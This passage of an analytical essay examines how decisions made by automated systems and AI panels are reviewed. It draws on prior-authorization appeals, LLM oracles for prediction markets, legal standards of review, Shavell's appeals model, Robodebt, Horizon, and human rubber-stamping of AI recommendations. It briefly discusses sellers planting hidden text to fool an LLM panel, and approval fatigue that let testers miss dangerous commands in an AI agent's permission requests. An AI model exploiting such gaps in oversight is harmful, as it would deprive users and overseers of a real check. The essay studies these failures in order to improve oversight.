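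A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was unreasonable. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. But HHS OIG's reviewers found that some requests were denied for missing documents even though the records already in the file were sufficient. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that the 2022 report was misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That is a fair point about the programme as a whole, but a high approval rate does little to show whether the denials were justified.

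Reversal rates also vary with the type of care and the insurer. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that insurers reversed 95% of the denials that patients appealed for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The American Hospital Association puts the figure at 97% for denials by NaviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth that handled half of all requests for these admissions. The rates were only 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

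The latest general figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), show that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. The drop in the reversal rate from 80.7% may not be a real improvement, because the new figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by enrolment. Insurers had to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals, so these figures alone are not enough to repeat the calculation above.

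Insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, reversed only 47% of appealed denials. One possible reason is that a Medicare Advantage insurer must send the case to an independent reviewer if it upholds its own denial. HHS OIG has suggested that this requirement makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. If so, a high reversal rate can partly reflect an appeals process that is working.

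### When a panel disagrees

Software can also flag doubtful cases before anyone complains. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as elections. For each question, three language models received the same search results, up to ten in total. Each model answered yes or no and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. The models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, were small or dated by the standards of late 2026. The paper's text names the OpenAI model as GPT-5 nano, but its results tables list GPT-4o.

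Voting barely improved accuracy. The best single model was right on 82.42% of questions, a simple majority on 82.93%, and a confidence-weighted vote on 83.43%. But agreement and confidence were good indicators of which answers were correct. The table splits the majority vote's results at the median confidence of 0.91, with error counts calculated from Kota's percentages.

| Panel's answer | Questions | Correct | Errors |
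|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous, low confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split, low confidence | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

Kota proposes automatically closing only the unanimous, high-confidence questions, which make up 47% of the total. Humans would receive the other 626, of which the panel got 191 wrong. If they decided well, they would catch most of the panel's errors, but they would spend more than two-thirds of their effort on questions the panel had already answered correctly. An operator could also send questions on some subjects straight to a human, since weighted voting was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies.

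The 97.87% figure measures how often the panel matched Kalshi's own ruling, so a correct answer counts as wrong if the exchange made a mistake. Kota also chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions used to measure accuracy. Many of the 1,189 questions were closely related, since they came from only 703 separate markets. Accuracy could easily be lower on a new set of questions.

In another version of the test, the models saw one another's reasoning and could change their answers, and accuracy fell to 76.11%. The models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. This is weak support for Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. When all three models agreed before the debate, they were right only 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% in the version without debate. Something other than the exchange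 of arguments therefore seems to explain most of the gap, possibly a difference in the prompts.

### Errors that every model shares

The three models were unanimously wrong on 114 of 1,189 questions, more than half of the majority vote's 203 errors. Each was wrong about 18% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.6% of the questions (0.18³), or roughly seven. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

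Some of the shared errors came from shared evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Kota gave every model the same search results, which made such errors more likely. Separate searches might have produced some disagreement.

Others came from similar reasoning. On a question about whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models worked this out but still answered no, because no source explicitly confirmed that a bill had become law. Separate searches might not have helped.

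Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all share. If three copies of one model always gave the same answers, a system that relied on disagreement would never escalate a case, however often they were wrong. Low confidence flagged 102 of Kota's 114 unanimous errors but missed the other 12.

Manipulation makes this worse. A seller who finds hidden text that fools all three models would get a unanimous and probably confident answer, and the system closes such cases without human review. Kota did not test the panel against anyone trying to deceive it, so the 97.87% figure does not apply to a marketplace where sellers can make money by deceiving the panel.

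### Language models on contested markets

Kota's questions were mostly ones that nobody had disputed. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five language models on 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed and that UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote, had then settled. The researchers asked each model every question three times and took each model's majority answer. Agreement with UMA's result ranged from 71.43% for a search version of GPT-4o to 89.58% for DeepSeek V3.1.

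As with Kota's study, this measures agreement with the existing final authority. If interested token holders had swung a vote, a model that matched the result would have scored a point. Wen and colleagues relied on a prompt instruction to limit the models to information from before the vote, so a model could still have come across the outcome.

Asking the same model again is also a poor test of whether its answer is right. Alibaba's Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 249 questions but agreed with UMA on only 231, so on at least 18 questions it repeated an answer that contradicted UMA's result.

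Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes. They gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which users had later disputed, and asked which ones those were. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model was right 57% of the time and missed about two-thirds of the disputed markets, while the worst was right 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting news reports. In one market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. The question probably seemed clear until he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers that only some traders considered a suit. An operator can screen rules for obvious gaps, but it will still need a way to escalate an unclear rule after a case has begun.

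### A month in the marketplace

Suppose the marketplace's panel performs like Kota's, and the marketplace automatically closes only unanimous, high-confidence cases. Of its 10,000 monthly disputes, about 4,700 close without a human, and about 100 of those decisions are wrong. The other 5,300 go to human reviewers, and the panel would have decided about 1,600 of those wrongly. At 20 minutes per case, the marketplace needs 11 full-time reviewers for the 5,300 cases, whereas one reviewer could handle the 500 appeals in the earlier example.

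The marketplace does not know that there are 100 errors among the closed cases. Some losers will appeal, but how many do so depends on how many buyers' agents check the result, so a month with few appeals may still have many errors. To estimate the number of errors, the marketplace has humans decide a random 300 of the 4,700 closed cases again, which takes about 100 hours. They find about six errors, or 2%, which suggests 94 among all the closed cases. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from 35 to 200. A year of such audits would narrow the range to roughly 80 to 125 a month, if the panel and the cases stayed much the same.

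The audit directly corrects only the six errors it finds, but it can help find others if several of them share a cause. If four of the six involve duplicate reviews, the marketplace can search all its closed cases for disputes about duplicates and send those to a human. A jump from six errors to 20 would be far too large to put down to chance, and would be a reason to stop closing cases automatically until someone finds the cause.

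Rare fraud is harder to catch this way. If a seller fools the panel in ten cases a month, the chance that the 300 include even one of them is only about 48%. The marketplace could improve those odds by sampling expensive cases more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

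## How much a human reviewer may reopen and change

A marketplace that has a human recheck its panel's decisions must also tell the reviewer how far they may depart from the panel. Lawyers call this rule the standard of review. Courts use several standards, and the choice of standard can change the outcome of a case.

### Four standards, four results

Suppose the marketplace's terms promise "a fair refund" when data falls short of its listing. In the $2,000 case, the panel accepts that repeated reviews are a defect. It looks only for exact copies, finds 1,000 among the 50,000 reviews, and says a fair refund would be proportional, or $40. It then refuses to order even that because the buyer's agent has filed other claims this month. A human reviewer finds 10,000 repeats, most of which differ from the original only by a date or a space. The reviewer also thinks the data is useless to a buyer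 who wanted to measure customer opinion.

The weakest standard covers only procedure. The reviewer checks that the panel had jurisdiction, considered both sides' evidence and had no stake in the result. The panel passes these checks, so the buyer gets nothing. American courts review arbitration awards in roughly this way.

Abuse of discretion is a slightly stronger standard of review. Discretion is the freedom to choose among several acceptable answers, and a reviewer steps in only if the choice was "beyond the pale of reasonable justification", a phrase from a Ninth Circuit guide to these standards (2022). The buyer's other claims are unrelated to this dataset, so the refusal fails even this lenient test. The reviewer accepts the panel's count and orders $40.

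The clear error standard applies to findings of fact. The reviewer looks at all the evidence but reverses only on a "definite and firm conviction" that the first decider made a mistake. The copies are in the file, so the reviewer corrects the count to 10,000, keeps the panel's proportional method and orders $400.

In a fresh decision, or review *de novo*, the reviewer treats the case as if nobody had decided it. They can also reject the proportional method and refund the full $2,000.

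In real courts, these standards overlap. A ruling that rests on a clearly wrong fact also counts as an abuse of discretion, so an American court might reach $400 under that standard as well. Within a single case, courts also decide questions of law afresh, including what a contract means, but review facts for clear error. According to the Ninth Circuit guide, the standard for a question that mixes law and fact depends on whether answering it mostly means developing a principle for other cases or weighing the details of this one. Other sellers will write "50,000 customer reviews" in their listings, so a reviewer should decide afresh whether those words allow repeats. The number of copies in this seller's file matters only in this case, so the reviewer should check it for clear error.

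Some people who work with automated decisions have less power than any of these standards would give them. In October 2026, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised a digital tool that assesses people for aged care, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Human assessors cannot change the tool's result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027.

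### Whether a model deserves deference

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the usual reasons for deferring to a first decider in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A city in North Carolina had hired a man with a physical education degree as its recreation director over a woman who taught school. The trial judge found sex discrimination, partly because the teacher's wider experience made her better qualified. An appeals court thought the job was mainly about athletics and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the first ruling because both views of the job were plausible, and a judge who chooses between two permissible views has not made a clear error.

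The Court reasoned that trial judges see and hear the witnesses and, through practice, become expert at finding facts. Repeating their work would take a lot of resources and add little accuracy, and the parties have already put their effort into the trial. The Court applied this reasoning even to findings based only on documents.

These reasons are much weaker for the marketplace's panel. It sees the same file as the reviewer and no witnesses, and the reviewer could also phone the seller. Unlike a judge, who learns from experience, a model does not learn from its own rulings unless someone retrains it, and its skill may vary widely by subject, as it did in Kota's test. Repeating a two-day trial is expensive, whereas rereading the dataset file takes about 20 minutes. The two agents may have spent only seconds on the first round.

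Test results could provide a better reason to defer. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes this for American government agencies that use AI. If an agency had tested its system, monitored it and obtained independent verification, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decisions were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The marketplace could defer to its panel on the kinds of dispute where audits find few errors. But a low average error rate is weak evidence about an unusual case, so a losing party who points to 9,000 uncounted copies should still get a careful review.

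Caputo also warns that an explanation of an AI system's output may not reflect what actually drove it. This is a particular problem for abuse-of-discretion review, in which the reviewer mostly judges reasons. A language model can write a plausible paragraph for almost any result, so a reviewer who asks only whether the reasons are plausible will uphold almost everything. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that humans cannot review how a "black box" algorithm functions. That is a good objection to reviewing the panel's reasoning, but a reviewer can still count duplicates without knowing how the panel counted them.

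Even so, a fresh decision is not always the best choice. Suppose the human in the earlier example, who is right 90% of the time when deciding afresh, instead applies the clear-error standard and reverses only 60% of the panel's wrong decisions, but also only 2% of its right ones.

| Cases reviewed | Wrong at the start | Net gain from fresh decisions | Net gain from clear-error review |
|---|---|---|---|
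| All 10,000 | 1,040 | 936 − 896 = 40 | 624 − 179 = 445 |
| 500 appeals, half of them justified | 250 | 225 − 25 = 200 | 150 − 5 = 145 |

With these figures, fresh decisions do better when more than about 21% of the reviewed cases are wrong. A reviewer should therefore have wide powers over appeals if most people who appeal have a good case. The rule may not fully control what reviewers do, since people differ in how readily they follow software. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time.

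### Shavell's model of appeals

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that people who appeal will often have a good case, because losers tend to know something about whether the first decider went wrong. If mostly wronged losers appeal, the system can correct mistakes cheaply because it re-examines only a few cases.

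In the model, a loser appeals if the chance of reversal multiplied by the stake exceeds the cost of appealing. A wronged loser has a better chance of reversal, and so a higher expected return. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) uses Rc for the expected return from an appeal when the first decision was wrong, Rn for the return when it was right, and c for the cost. If Rc > c > Rn, only wronged losers appeal. If the cost is so low that everyone appeals, the system can add a fee f so that Rc > c + f > Rn. If the cost is so high that nobody appeals, it can pay a subsidy s so that Rc > c − s > Rn.

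In a $2,000 dispute with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, a wrongly rejected buyer can expect $1,800 from an appeal (0.9 × $2,000), and a rightly rejected buyer can expect $200 (0.1 × $2,000). If an appeal costs $50 to prepare, both will appeal. A $300 fee raises the cost to $350, so only the wrongly rejected buyer will appeal. Any fee between $150 and $1,750 would have this effect.

If all 10,000 monthly disputes were like this one, the fee would cut appeals from 10,000 to 1,040 and review time from about 3,300 hours to 350. The reviewers would still correct 936 wrong decisions, but they would no longer overturn 896 right ones. Refunding the $300 fee to winners would make it fairer, because the wronged buyer would then lose only $30 on average and the rightly rejected buyer $270.

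The fee has to vary with the amount in dispute, because a $300 fee would deter everyone from appealing a $200 dispute. In a $40 dispute, even a wronged buyer expects to recover only $36 from an appeal that costs $50, so they would not appeal even if there were no fee. A $20 subsidy would make that appeal worthwhile without tempting a buyer whose claim was rightly rejected, who expects to recover only $4. But spending $20 and using a reviewer's time to correct a $40 mistake makes sense mainly if the same mistake affects other cases.

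Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell's assumption that appeal judges ignore what a loser's decision to appeal reveals. If only wronged losers appealed, a judge could reverse every appealed decision without reading the case, but then every loser would have a reason to appeal. Shavell replied that judges base their decisions on what happened at trial. Civil procedure teachers told him that citing the appeal as a reason would be unseemly for a judge and perhaps grounds for reversal. That custom would not restrain an AI reviewer trained on past appeals, which could learn to treat an appeal as evidence of error without ever citing it.

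### When the assumptions fail

Real appeals do not separate losers who were wronged from those who weren't nearly so well. Shavell (2009) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three-quarters of American appeals fail. Deferential standards probably account for some of the failures, since a court can uphold a decision that it thinks is wrong. But people also appeal too readily because they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's. In Shavell's example, a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs $100,000 in total, of which the loser pays $40,000. The loser will appeal if the chance of success is above 16%, although the appeal is worth its full cost only if the chance is above 40%.

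A fee could close that gap in theory, but Shavell sees "substantial impediments" in practice, partly because the authorities lack the information to set it. He recommends letting losers choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary look, after which the court may end the case. In his example, a preliminary look that costs $20,000 is the better choice when the chance of success is between 23% and 69%. The marketplace could offer a five-minute check on the same principle.

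Neither a fee nor a preliminary look helps losers who don't know they were wronged. Michigan's unemployment agency sent fraud notices to people's old addresses, and a buyer's agent may never count the duplicates. If only 30% of the marketplace's 1,040 wronged losers notice the error, 728 wrong decisions will stand no matter how good the reviewer is.

The basic model also compares the fee with what the loser expects to win and ignores whether the loser can afford it. A person without $300 can't appeal, even with a 90% chance of recovering $2,000, whereas a large seller can treat the fee as a routine expense. This inequality can affect the first decision too. In Hübert's model (*Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, 2019), a trial judge who has no bias but strongly dislikes being reversed ends up favouring the side with more resources. A marketplace that trained its panel to avoid reversals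 could get the same result, because the panel would learn which users tend to appeal.

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal leads judges to make better initial decisions. That threat may not affect a panel of AI models. A model has no reputation to protect, so a reversal changes its later rulings only if someone retrains it or rewrites its instructions.

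Finally, the model works only if the reviewer can tell right decisions from wrong ones. If the reviewer reverses half of all appeals at random, every loser in a $2,000 dispute, wronged or not, can expect an average of $1,000 from appealing. If the reviewer always upholds the panel, every loser can expect nothing. In both cases Rc equals Rn, and no fee or subsidy can separate the wronged losers from the rest. Few appeals may therefore mean that losers think appealing is pointless.

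### Robodebt

An appeal usually corrects one decision, but software repeats its mistakes. Suppose the panel wrongly rejects 200 buyers' claims a month because it checks only for exact copies. Ten of the buyers appeal, and a reviewer correctly refunds all ten. The other 190 have still lost money, and the panel will make the same mistake next month.

For years, Australia's Robodebt scheme used annual tax data to estimate what welfare recipients had earned each fortnight and automatically issued debt notices when the estimate suggested an overpayment. People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could review the merits of a debt and set it aside. In 2017 the tribunal found the debts legally unenforceable and the method inaccurate, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

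The scheme continued anyway. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later examined why. It found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" of tribunal member Terry Carney and others, as quoted in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The department instead accepted each loss, giving up a few debts, and went on averaging incomes.

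Some officials may not have known about the rulings. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read the key decision, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a weak excuse, since the workload would be about 33 decisions per person a year.

The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, more than two years after the 2017 ruling. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The tribunal could examine a single debt in full but had no effective power over the method that produced it. Several of the commission's recommendations are meant to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions.

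### The Horizon convictions

In Britain the errors were criminal convictions, which the courts corrected one at a time. From 1999, the Post Office managed its branches' accounts with a system called Horizon. Faulty Horizon data supported more than 700 convictions of the people who ran those branches, mostly for theft and fraud, according to The Justice Gap's *Five more Horizon Scandal convictions set aside*. Post & Parcel's *Post Office Horizon Scandal* (2024) reports that courts had overturned only 100 by February 1, 2024. Each convicted person had to come forward, and the Post Office was still encouraging others to do so.

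The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) then quashed all the remaining convictions within its scope on May 24, 2024, without an appeal or a request. Officials took much longer to work out whose convictions these were. In the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025), 40 of the 944 records lacked enough data to trace a conviction. By late 2025 the government had assessed 1,002 people and found that the Act had cleared 611 of them of at least one conviction, according to a summary of the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026).

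The Act gave up some precision for speed. A law that quashes convictions by category will also clear anyone in the category who did steal, and it can leave out people with the same complaint. The Act did not cover Scotland, which passed its own version. By February 2026 the Scottish law had quashed convictions in 64 of the 100 cases that officials assessed, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* (2026). People convicted on evidence from Capture, an earlier Post Office system, still need individual review by the CCRC, the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

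Clearing the Horizon convictions as a group was probably worth the risk of clearing some guilty people. The convictions shared a cause, the courts had cleared about one in seven, and leaving an innocent person convicted is worse than clearing a guilty one years later. Group clearance would be harder to defend for errors with many unrelated causes, because belonging to the group would then be weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong.

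### Power over the system

In 2017, an Australian tribunal member could not have stopped income averaging with only the power to cancel individual debts. A reviewer first has to see other cases, because a miscounted dataset looks like a slip until the same error turns up in 20 of them and suggests a bad instruction. The reviewer also needs the power to suspend the instruction and to have closed cases with the same fault reopened, since most of the losing parties never appealed.

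A milder option is to require an operator that loses a case to either apply the ruling to all similar cases or challenge it publicly within 30 days. Under this rule, the Australian department would have had to give up averaging or defend it openly.

The main objection to such powers is that they turn a reviewer into a legislator. A general ruling on duplicates would affect sellers who had no chance to argue against it and cannot vote the reviewer out. The reviewer may also know too little to write a good rule. Duplicates are a defect in customer reviews but normal in weather readings, and someone who has seen only files of customer reviews might ban them in both.

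Courts already make some rules this way when they decide questions of law that will guide later cases, though a legislature can often change the rule afterwards. Even if the reviewer is denied this power, whoever edits the panel's instructions can still change the rule for 10,000 marketplace disputes a month, possibly without telling anyone. Caputo argues that when an update to an agency's AI materially changes the standard it applies, the agency has amended its rule and should give notice and explain the expected effects.

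The marketplace could let the reviewer suspend an instruction that conflicts with the published terms, and have the owner write the replacement after giving buyers and sellers notice. For example, the reviewer could stop the panel from counting only exact copies, because that method misses defects the terms cover. Only the owner could require every listing to state its number of unique reviews, because that would be a new rule. The division is less clear where the terms have a gap, because if the reviewer suspends one reading of "50,000 customer reviews", the other applies until the owner acts.

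If the panel miscounted, reopening closed cases gives buyers what the terms had always promised. But if the reviewer only chose between two reasonable readings of a listing, the new reading should apply only to later sales, because sellers who relied on the other reading would have a fair complaint.

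## Rubber-stamping and how to detect it

A reviewer can have wide powers over the panel's decisions and still approve nearly all of them unread. Operators often check for this by counting how often reviewers override the panel. That count is easy to get, but it is weak evidence of whether the review does any good.

### Two rates

About 30% of the decisions that the marketplace escalates are wrong (1,600 of 5,300). Suppose three hypothetical reviewers each check the same 1,000 escalated decisions, 300 of which are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 100 decisions, 95 of which were wrong. Reviewer B overrides 100 at random, so about 30 of those were wrong and 70 were right. Reviewer C approves all 1,000.

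| Reviewer | Overrides | Share of wrong decisions overridden | Share of right decisions overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 of 300 (32%) | 5 of 700 (0.7%) | 210 |
| B | 100 | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 340 |
| C | 0 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 300 |

A and B have the same override rate, yet B leaves more errors than C, who overrode nothing. To tell A and B apart, the marketplace needs both the catch rate (the share of wrong decisions a reviewer overrides) and the false-override rate (the share of right decisions they override). B's two rates are equal, so B was no more likely to override a wrong decision than a right one. By the definition used here, B and C are both rubber stamps, though B looks more independent.

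A reviewer whose catch rate is higher than their false-override rate can still add errors overall, because the panel makes more right decisions than wrong ones. With 300 wrong decisions and 700 right ones, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 2.3 times the false-override rate. If the panel improved until it was right 95% of the time, the catch rate would have to be more than 19 times the false-override rate. A reviewer who reduces errors now could therefore start adding them as the panel improves, even if the reviewer's own work stays the same.

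Published figures often give only the override rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If VioGén is right 95% of the time, the officers' overrides might have caught every error or none. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that some official guidance nevertheless treats too much agreement as a sign that the machine is really deciding. However, a reviewer could meet a 10% override quota by overriding the wrong cases.

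People can also override an AI more often without their overrides becoming more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system predicted from biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she", because they suspected gender bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

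To measure the two rates, the marketplace could extend its random audit to 200 of the reviewed cases and have two experienced people decide each one without seeing the panel's answer or the reviewer's. They would find that the panel got about 60 wrong and 140 right. A would have overridden about 19 of the 60 and one of the 140, while B would have overridden about six of the 60 and 14 of the 140. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. At 20 minutes a case for each person, the audit would take about 130 hours in total.

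### Approving an AI agent's actions

The clearest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask for permission by default before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a careful user would also have approved nearly all of them.

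Anthropic measured the catch rate with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users reject 3% of ordinary requests, which is a rough estimate of the false-override rate, although those users are different people doing real work. By that comparison, testers could distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones early in a session but could barely do so after 50 requests.

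The company was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not have damaged anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, missing a command that was meant to be obvious is a poor result. If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have added only six catches to the automated check's 937.

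Users of the same product rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and give the user something to disagree with. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that people who can only let a machine proceed or stop it may be especially prone to fatigue and to trusting the machine too much. The 39% rejection rate is consistent with that argument, though nobody has shown that the rejected plans were the bad ones.

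### Experiments on people reviewing machines

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment, led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School, on whether giving reasons with an AI recommendation helps evaluators. The 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. The proposals were entries in a global health contest, and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*. One group worked alone. A second saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, by now an old model, and a third saw the recommendation with written reasons.

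Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Adding the AI's reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions over the recommendation alone. The 2025 version of the study found that both AI groups did better than people working alone. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that in the newer version, only the group without reasons did. Evaluators who read reasons looked less closely at the proposals and overrode fewer recommendations that should have been overridden, which lowered the catch rate. The effect was strongest in borderline cases. Wright (2026) notes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the study judged correctness by an independent expert panel, and experts can be wrong about which ideas will work.

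Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether being able to correct a machine's advice changes how people use it. In their experiment, summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at ETH, a Swiss technical university, predicted strangers' results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers made the two sets of advice almost identical. When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% preferred the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly wrong, and when they did adjust the worst advice, they changed it less.

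This finding is worrying because people usually defend human review as a safeguard against the worst errors. But the students had little means of recognising a bad prediction because they saw only a short profile, whereas a marketplace reviewer can open the file and count what is in it.

Professional training does not remove the problem. EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for France's data protection regulator, reports on another experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Clinicians who saw a machine's recommendation did about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the machine alone. When the recommendation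 was wrong, the clinicians who saw it did worse than those who did not.

The employer's wishes also influence human decisions. The European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and another that was not. EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

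A more accurate machine can make reviewers less careful, because when errors are rare, checking seldom benefits the person who does it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which a better AI system could produce worse joint results for this reason, and tests it on 181 recruiters reviewing 44 résumés. In Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly conclude that the pay a firm needs to offer to motivate people to watch an AI may rise as the AI becomes more reliable.

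### When review helped

Some results are better. Green, who is mostly sceptical, cites an evaluation of a child-welfare risk tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of its errors. They probably had information about the families that the score left out. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control how biased each was. They accept that this limits how far the result applies to real systems, whose makers may not know where the bias lies.

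Digital Health Insights covered a study in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. A review system's operator could therefore send cases that reviewers feel unsure about to a second person.

The reviewers who did well seem to have had something to check the machine's answer against. Those who had only that answer and their own hunch mostly made the results worse or no better. This evidence comes from a handful of studies on very different tasks, so the pattern may not hold.

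### Green's objection to human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that humans keep discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of the three approaches works, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and usually make the result worse by overriding it. For example, American judges who departed from risk scores often did so to detain people who would have been released based on their scores.

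Green's second argument is that the policies let officials adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject, because they believe a human will catch its errors, and then blame the human when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

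The first argument is strongest for predictions. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, so a judge who doubts a risk score can only replace it with another prediction. Many disputes are about things that have already happened, which a reviewer can check. The second argument is harder to answer because it applies even when review works fairly well. A marketplace that advertises human review may feel less need to fix its panel, and it can easily blame the reviewer who missed the duplicates.

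EDPS lists 12 wrong assumptions about oversight. One is that software will hand over control when it meets a case it cannot handle. Another is that an operator can override the system in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Advisers were allowed to change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. If advisers had caught few of the algorithm's errors, that would have reflected the managers more than the advisers' judgment.

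### The Board of Immigration Appeals

Judges can rubber-stamp other judges' decisions too. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the U.S. Justice Department, hears appeals from the decisions of immigration judges, who decide whether to deport people. In 2002 the department had a large backlog and made review by one member the norm, instead of review by a panel of three. A member who thought the result was correct and any errors were harmless could issue an "affirmance without opinion", a short standard order that gave no reasons.

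Nobody can detect rubber-stamping from a one-member order of the Board of Immigration Appeals, because the order looks the same whether the member studied the file for an hour or glanced at it. Many more people took their cases to the federal appeals courts. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner wrote that his court had reversed the Board at least partly in 40% of the 136 petitions it had decided on the merits over a year. Those petitions were not a random sample, and not all of them came from one-member orders. But the Board had let through about 54 decisions that a court then found seriously wrong, which is a lot for a body whose job was to catch such errors.

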